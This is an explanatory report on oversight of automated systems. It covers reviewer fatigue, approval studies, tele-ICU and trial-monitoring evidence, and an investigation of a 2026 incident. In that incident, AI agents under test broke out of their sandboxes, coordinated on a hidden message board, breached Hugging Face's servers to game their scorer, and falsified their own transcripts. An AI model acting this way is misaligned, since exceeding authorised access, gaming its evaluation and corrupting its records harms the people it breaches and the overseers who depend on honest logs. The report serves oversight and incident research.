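A reviewer's detection rate can fall during a shift. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. Their detection rate dropped by 10% to 15% after about half an hour. A person watching a stream of ordinary payments for a rare bad one has a similar job, so a four-hour shift watching a live feed is probably a poor use of a reviewer's time.

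Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people begin to dismiss alerts without checking them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. It concludes that the program that sends 500 can be less safe, and that the safest number of referrals is lower than the total number of actions. This result comes from a model of human fatigue, not an experiment on people.

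Suppose a sensitive screen flags 9 of the day's 10 harmful actions along with 1,000 harmless ones, and the overworked reviewers recognise 30% of the harmful actions they see, so they catch about three. A stricter screen flags only 6 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones, but the reviewers have time to look properly and recognise 90% of the harmful ones, so they catch about five. To choose the right setting, the firm needs to know how its reviewers perform at different workloads as well as the software's detection rate.

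Automation bias is the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS also cites police in Durham, who used an algorithm to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on each suspect but frequently followed the algorithm.

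The payment goes through whether a fatigued reviewer dismisses the software's warnings or a trusting one accepts its reassurances. Showing how confident the system is might help, as the EDPS suggests, if the stated confidence is reliable. For large payments, the firm could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output.

### People who supervise agents

Recent evidence on people who approve an agent's actions is not encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people in the US, none of whom worked in software, to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport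 lounge pass.

Yan compared three arrangements. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the group. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Arrangement | People | Requests per person | Total time | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
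| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| AI model screens first | 44 | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The AI model referred all seven excess actions to the people in its group, who approved 46% of them. The screen cut the number of requests by almost half, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they didn't block more of the excess actions.

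The standing rules did worst because people mostly declined to make a firm rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the software prompted them, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. After adjustment, the group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people asked to approve each action. The difference from the AI-screened group was smaller and not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

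People may be less careless than these figures suggest. One of the seven excess actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved it, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. The same group blocked 68% of the other six. No real money or data was at risk, and professional reviewers might do better. But these people had only 18 decisions to make, in a session that lasted about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. A reviewer in Bristol might have hundreds a day, and bad requests would be much rarer than seven in 18.

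Reports from real use suggest that some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves any code hidden inside. These reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails, but they show that some failures come from the design of the prompt.

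*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Reducing the number of requests should help, but it wasn't enough in Yan's experiment, so the requests also need to be easier to judge.

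*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that might do this. The screen groups the agent's earlier actions by their combined consequences instead of listing them by time. For the three payments of £4,900, the Bristol reviewer would see a request to bring the total for a new account to £14,700, with the limit beside it. The reviewer could work this out from an ordinary log, but probably not in eight seconds.

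### Using AI to screen the log

People can't read 100,000 actions a day, but another AI model can. The model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven excess actions, but a model that catches only 65% of such actions would still flag all seven about one time in 20. Yan's model also flagged 3 of the 11 necessary actions. At that rate, an agent that took 100,000 actions a day would trigger about 27,000 false alerts.

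Yan also tested a model that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, so that software could apply the user's rules. If a user had banned a type of action, the software would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person only reduced the misses to 11%, because the model had high confidence in most of its wrong answers. For 5 of 10 deliberately difficult tools, the model gave different answers when Yan ran it again. These results matter for any plan that relies on the AI to refer cases it is unsure about. The EDPS also warns against relying on this, since automated systems often can't judge the limits of their own abilities.

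A second AI model helps catch harmful actions only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of harmful actions, and 8% of harmful actions are a kind that neither recognises. Adding the second model then reduces the misses only from 10% to about 8%, and a third or fourth model that also fails to recognise that kind would catch almost nothing more.

Shared blind spots are likely because developers train their models on much of the same text, and two models from the same company may be even more alike. Both might also accept the same false statement in an invoice. And both may overlook what a log leaves out, as two models from different developers often did in the tests by Dai and colleagues. The firm should therefore give the second check different evidence, such as the bank's records, or use a simple rule that doesn't depend on a language model.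 A rule that holds any payment to an account less than a week old will cause some false alarms, but persuasive wording in an invoice won't affect it.

Attackers may also target the reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. If an AI model writes the summaries for Bristol, each one should link to the original invoice and payment request.

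The best way to find out how well people and software perform together is to test them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the Leeds firm plants 20 bad payments in a month and the reviewers catch 12, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 200 planted payments and 120 catches, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The firm could also count the planted payments that two AI screens both miss, to learn some of the kinds of error that neither detects.

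Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how many errors the reviewer catches. Software also has to stop the planted errors before they reach the bank. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends moving reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from the approvals they give. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly shouldn't be the only person who can hold a payment.

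### Remote intensive care

Reviewers can catch more problems without improving the final outcome. Some of the best evidence on this comes from intensive care. In a tele-ICU, specialists at another site help look after patients in an intensive care unit (ICU), using some combination of live readings, medical records and video. Researchers can compare how many patients die and how long they stay with and without this remote help.

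Thomas, Lucke and colleagues (2009) studied six ICUs in five US hospitals before and after remote monitoring began (*Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients*). They found no overall improvement in deaths or length of stay. Sicker patients were more likely to survive after the change, but less sick patients did no better or did worse.

The remote team worked under serious handicaps. Kim, in *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?*, points out that the team couldn't see doctors' orders or progress notes in real time, and the hospitals had to fax the notes every day. The patients' own doctors gave the team full authority over treatment for only about a third of patients. For the rest, it could step in only in a life-threatening emergency.

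Two years later, *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*, by Lilly, Cody and colleagues, described a much more successful programme at a teaching hospital in Massachusetts. Deaths in intensive care fell from 10.7% of 1,529 patients before the programme to 8.6% of 4,761 patients treated with it, or about one fewer death per 48 patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Telemedicine use in ICUs lowers mortality rates*. UMass Medical School's *Remote electronic monitoring helps critically ill patients* (2011) also reports fewer preventable complications and shorter stays.

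The remote staff in Massachusetts had the electronic medical record, scans and a video link. Software alerted them to worrying trends and abnormal test results, and they checked whether anyone at the bedside had responded. They also looked for departures from each patient's daily goals. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that after-hours reviews of treatment plans and faster responses to alerts may have contributed to the improvement.

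But this was one hospital, and everyone involved knew when the programme had started. Pierson notes in *ICU Telemedicine Can Improve Patient Outcomes* that the hospital was well staffed, already used daily checklists, and had medical staff who accepted the new system. A hospital this committed to improvement might have reduced deaths in other ways during the same period, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate those reductions from the programme's effect.

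### The randomised trial in Brazil

A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning some units to the new arrangement and others to usual care at the same time. *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports one such trial, TELESCOPE, in 30 ICUs in Brazil. The trial included 17,024 patients, 1,794 of them in an initial period before the programme began.

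In half of the units, a remote intensive-care specialist led daily discussions of the patients with the local team, supplied treatment guidelines, and met the team every month to review its performance. The average stay was 8.1 days in these units and 7.1 days in the others. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, and the results were compatible with a stay between 5% shorter and 24% longer. Hospital deaths and infection rates didn't differ significantly either.

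ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) gives some of the researchers' possible explanations. The programme relied on a doctor and may have neglected the work of specialist nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists. Some units may have lacked the staff or equipment to follow the advice. The pandemic also strained the hospitals, although it isn't clear why that would affect one group more than the other.

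TELESCOPE is the strongest of these three studies, but it tested daily remote advice, whereas the Massachusetts programme used continuous monitoring by people who could respond at once. A specialist who joins a discussion once a day can improve a treatment plan but won't see a patient's blood pressure fall at 3 a.m. The trial is good evidence that daily remote advice isn't enough by itself in hospitals like these, but much weaker evidence about continuous monitoring.

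Authority may be part of the explanation. Critical Care Reviews notes that tele-ICUs range from teams that monitor patients continuously and have the authority to act, to teams that make scheduled rounds and only offer advice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues, which Lantry cites in an article for critical-care professionals, attributes lower mortality and shorter stays to remote teams with decision-making authority. This fits the weak results from the hospitals that mostly withheld that authority. But hospitals that trust a remote team with decisions may also give it better data and follow its advice more readily, so authority might not be the cause.

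Later studies have not settled the matter. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* describes a before-and-after study of 118,990 patients in 56 ICUs, where deaths in intensive care fell by about 20%. It also describes a study of more than 500 US hospitals, in which deaths fell overall, but the fall was statistically significant at only a minority of the hospitals that adopted tele-ICU. In Japan, *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* found lower mortality among 26,684 patients after three units adopted remote care, but again the units were not randomly assigned.

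Better supervision can also improve the staff's work without a measurable benefit to patients. In ERIC, a randomised trial in the Berlin area, remote support made staff more likely to follow recommended practices but didn't directly improve clinical outcomes, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* for TELESCOPE's successor. That trial covers 25 Brazilian ICUs. Its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, supplements the daily rounds with care from a wider team and a programme to improve quality and safety.

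The firm in Leeds should measure both the number of alerts that Bristol reviews, which is the equivalent of following recommended practice, and the outcome, which is the amount of money that goes to the wrong people. It could follow TELESCOPE's example by first introducing remote review in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

### Checking clinical trials from a distance

Companies and universities that test new treatments, like the Leeds firm, must choose between checking everything and checking selectively. A large trial may involve hundreds of hospitals, or sites. Traditionally, monitors visit each site and compare the trial's data with patients' medical records. The alternatives are to visit less often and concentrate on the greatest risks, or to work from a central office and look for problems in the data.

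In the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to one of two monitoring approaches. At 104 sites, monitors checked every patient's data against the original records. At the other 109, they made fewer visits and checked less. In trials of intermediate risk, for example, they confirmed that every patient existed and had given consent, and checked other key data for at least 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. They also checked everything for one patient per site, to look for systematic errors.

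Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients without knowing which approach each site had used. They found at least one major problem for 64% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others. The trials were very different, and once Brosteanu and colleagues adjusted for this, there was almost no difference between the two approaches. They had decided in advance to tolerate an increase in major problems equivalent to a rise from 7% to 12%, and the result ruled out an increase that large. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site and could have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by at most 8.2 percentage points.

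Brosteanu and colleagues had expected major problems for 5% to 10% of patients, but found them for 18% to 99%, depending on the trial. They blamed many of these on rules that were too complicated or specific. Monitoring helped correct some errors, but there was no sign that it prevented new ones. If half the payments Bristol holds turn out to break a rule, the firm should consider whether the rule makes sense before hiring more reviewers.

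Extensive monitoring may have had one advantage. Of the serious medical events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% were never reported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the lighter approach. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, and all but a few of its lightly monitored sites still received visits, so it doesn't show that a central office can monitor trials without site visits.

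*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing that. The study was part of START, an international trial of HIV treatment. All 196 sites had central monitoring and checks by local staff, and 99 of them also received a yearly visit from a monitor. At the visited sites, 6.4% of participants had a major problem on record, compared with 3.8% at the others.

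The sites with visits probably recorded more problems because the visits found ones that central and local checks had missed. If the sites without visits had the same underlying rate, about 144 of their 2,264 participants had a problem that a visit would have helped to find, but the records showed only 85. On that assumption, central and local checks alone missed around 40% of the participants with problems.

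The visits cost just over $2 million, or about $37,000 for each additional participant with a known problem. Most of the problems concerned consent forms, eligibility or late reports, and Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had limited value to the trial. Whether visits are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed problem could do. A firm might accept the same 40% miss rate for late invoices but not for payments to an account that a criminal controls.

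Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of the evidence, found only eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. It combined two large ones and estimated that the risk of a major problem was almost the same with risk-based and extensive monitoring (risk ratio 1.03, plausible range 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane had moderate certainty in this result and in START's, but low or very low certainty in most of the others. One of these less certain results came from a pilot study in which monitors found about as much by checking medical records remotely as they did on site. This suggests that distance may matter less than access to the original records.

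Central checks can also show where to send people. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, used statistics to pick out 12 sites with unusual data. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of them, but at only 2 of 9 comparison sites. Local teams had suspected problems at some of the comparison sites, so the statistics seem to have been a better guide than local opinion. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is based on only 21 sites and most of the problems were minor.

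An overseer of AI agents could use the same approach, with basic checks on every payment, closer checks on the risky ones, and a full investigation wherever the overall pattern looks odd. These studies can't establish how well it would work against deliberate concealment. Wyman Engen and colleagues found no fraud or altered data at any of the START sites, with or without visits. A monitor can find a hospital's honest mistakes in its records, but an agent or employee who wants to hide a payment may change the data that the central office uses to decide where to look.

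## Reconstructing what AI agents did in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents tried to change the records of their own actions, and some succeeded in small ways. OpenAI was testing these agents when hundreds of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and a team of outside researchers later tried to reconstruct what had happened, so the incident is a good test of how far people can trust an agent's records.

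### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. But all the agents installed software from Artifactory, a shared internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there.

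*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another independent research group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

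Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. They soon worked out the flags by other means. But they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

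In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

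| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July outage don't learn what this means |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the internal network | Staff trace this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the test can continue |
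| 5 July | An alert follows the collapse of Artifactory under heavy use by agents | Staff find that agents had administrator access, rebuild Artifactory and resume testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual use of credentials | Staff start to shut the tests down and make the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The rebuild on 6 July cleared the message board, but only as a side effect. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new one.

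The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of these warnings. The records reached the right people, who correctly worked out what the agents were doing but then made the wrong decision about how to respond. More detailed logs would probably not have changed that decision, but a rule against agents communicating across separate tests might have.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also extending its use of software that reads the agents' chain of thought. Before the incident, OpenAI had used the software mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

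That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an incident is easier to catch after studying it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company used hindsight to improve the monitor for its own investigation, and it isn't clear how much the everyday system shares this advantage. An extra day's warning also wouldn't have helped if staff had again let the test continue.

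### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* attributes this to software that looked for anomalies in the company's system data and combined them into a single signal. Vectra AI has an interest in this explanation because it sells security products, but the explanation fits the usual problem that each alert looks harmless by itself.

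Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI system but not who was running it. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company's first statement blamed an autonomous agent system for the entire intrusion. OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials in its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

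The companies linked their two independent records by matching the stolen credentials, which neither could have done alone. If Hugging Face already had the server's address on 17 July, a fuller exchange of information that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

### Three visits to OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. It supplied the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data were.

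On 3 August they asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to continue with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25%. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It also invited the investigators back.

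For the third visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts by a simple search for the name of the message board. Some of these were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

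They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This may be right, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish it. If 99 of 100 sampled messages have a known author, the true share for the whole board could plausibly be as low as 94.5%.

The test also starts from the message board, so it can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. The search that selected the transcripts would have missed such an agent too. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through Artifactory. A few agents also shared files through outside services, which neither the board nor the completeness test covered.

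The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, because an earlier AI search for deception had missed it. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a stage of a joint project was an agent's name. If they had published after the first or second visit, they would have left out the falsification, the finding that matters most to anyone who relies on transcripts.

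### Gaps and missing times

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because sandboxes sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent entries from the transcript and the agent's memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the activity. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from erased periods, both from the same agent. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

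Other transcripts stopped too early. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Allowing for both problems, the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could estimate this only because the board separately recorded the same events.

The transcripts also included approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as by checking its computer's date, and estimated the times in between. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had internet access that they weren't supposed to have.

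Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:20 at entry 140. The method gives every entry the same duration, so it puts entry 110 at 10:05. If a single command at entry 105 took 15 of the 20 minutes, entry 110 actually came at about 10:16.

To check the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the largest was around nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, which made the test easier than the real task. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by a few minutes at most.

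This repair was impressive and good enough to establish the order of events over several days, but it would be less useful in a dispute over which of two agents acted first. A harness that recorded the time of every action would have avoided the problem with almost no extra effort.

### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of the agent's actions or their results. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, because the agents were only testing whether they could falsify the record. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found little reasoning about how to deceive people.

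The true number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched for these cases missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. If agents had gone much further, the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. They saw none, but they don't rule out that possibility.

Agents also tried to delete earlier entries, particularly ones showing that they had seen the flag too soon. They could edit some logs inside their own sandboxes, but this didn't change the transcripts, which OpenAI stored elsewhere. The investigators found no successful deletions up to 13 July. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected existing entries, but agents had gained control of software that supplied some of the new ones.

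OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to change existing entries. Neither report settles this, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Until OpenAI explains the difference, it would be safer to assume that an agent with this much control can put false entries in its transcript.

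The copy of the message board may also be incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. That access probably allowed them to delete messages. The investigators think this unlikely because the agents had little reason to, but the investigators had no transcripts from those last days to check.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

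The transcripts were too long for people to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only one million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

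Wijk and colleagues gave most of this work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of the model, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they call the agents "often unreliable" and expect some errors remain.

They give several examples. One agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the third agent's description might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had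 approved the change.

The last example is the most worrying, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They found no specific instance of lying, but doubt they would have caught one.

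They could have reduced this risk by having another company's model analyze a sample of the transcripts and comparing the results. Still, the alternative to an imperfect AI analysis was almost no analysis. The findings that people could check directly, such as the number of messages or the existence of false entries, deserve more confidence than the AI's counts of what agents intended.

### Three accounts of the motive

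Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It inferred that the agents expected to find the test's reference solutions on the company's servers. OpenAI similarly wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these judgements closely, and they admit the two motives are often hard to separate.

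OpenAI's summary post partly supports the investigators. It says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they had read about the scorer. These agents no longer needed to steal the answer, so the investigators' explanation is probably closer to the truth.

Hugging Face could hardly have known this from the agents' actions alone. It recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, mostly or entirely from logs the agents had left on a sandbox, according to an extract from its timeline in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also described the attacker as a single AI agent, whereas the investigators counted about 700; many agents sharing stolen credentials can easily look like one from outside.

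The agents' written reasoning in the transcripts includes many statements that contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Even if such reasoning isn't always faithful, it is strong evidence that the agents were aware of the relevant rule.

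The accounts also differ on how many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40%, or at least 269 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198. If both figures are right, models had produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that they couldn't have solved as intended. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a record of scores wouldn't have revealed this. The creators' estimate may be too high, but a tester could find out by checking how the models obtained those flags.

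### Days, weeks and an hour

Other incidents in 2026 came to light much sooner or much later. Infosecurity Magazine described two of them, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The OpenAI agent that got into the portal went undetected for at least six weeks. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

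| Incident | Unauthorised access | Detection by the organisation running the agent | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | During a test | Contained within an hour | Not stated |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | After the fact | Public disclosure on 30 July |

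These cases are too few and too different to average, and the table omits undiscovered incidents. The fastest detection came from a simple signal, an unusual amount of outgoing data. OpenAI's staff got their decisive alert from a record of how software used its credentials. Neither method required understanding an agent's reasoning, although the reasoning was very useful later.

The time taken to notify those affected is separate from the time taken to detect an incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. In the Australian case, at least ten days passed between detection in August and the notice on 10 September. An organisation may need time to confirm what its agent did, but those affected can't change their passwords or examine their own logs until they know. An early warning that turns out to be wrong would usually do them less harm than a late warning.

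Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents had tried to hide what they had done, so developers had reason to expect that agents might interfere with their own records.

### The terms of outside access

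OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company responded, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore left out the message boards that appeared in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

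OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase many of the 100 or more quotations in their private report. It also removed some figures and details of how the sandboxes worked. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acknowledgement in the text, and they wrote that it hadn't. Readers can't check this themselves because they can't see the missing passages.

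The day before the first visit began, METR published a list of what outside investigators need. Its requests, as The Decoder reports them, are useful to compare with the access OpenAI granted.

| METR's request | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, by the third visit |
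| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the internal model, because it had shut the model down and encrypted it after the attack, and even its own researchers couldn't use it. But without access, nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would behave the same way again. METR also suggests training models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

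The investigators could use the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises, but they wrote much of the report elsewhere. In several places they explain that they couldn't confirm a detail, such as whether an agent had gone through with a risky experiment, because they had already left. Secure remote access would have let them check these details while writing. OpenAI could have let them view the transcripts without copying them, since it might reasonably worry about exposing trade secrets and working methods of attack.

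An obvious objection to this investigation is that OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and edited the result. The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. However, they admit that they considered whether a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and argue that such early access sets a valuable precedent.

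They have a point, because without OpenAI's cooperation there would have been no transcripts to examine and no public estimate of how many contained false entries. Their openness about the pressure also makes the report easier to assess. It seems reasonable to trust its factual findings, though it may be kinder in tone to OpenAI than a report by investigators with a legal right to the data.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate access after an incident began. If they had been at OpenAI in June and able to see its security alerts, they might have questioned the decision to let the test continue.

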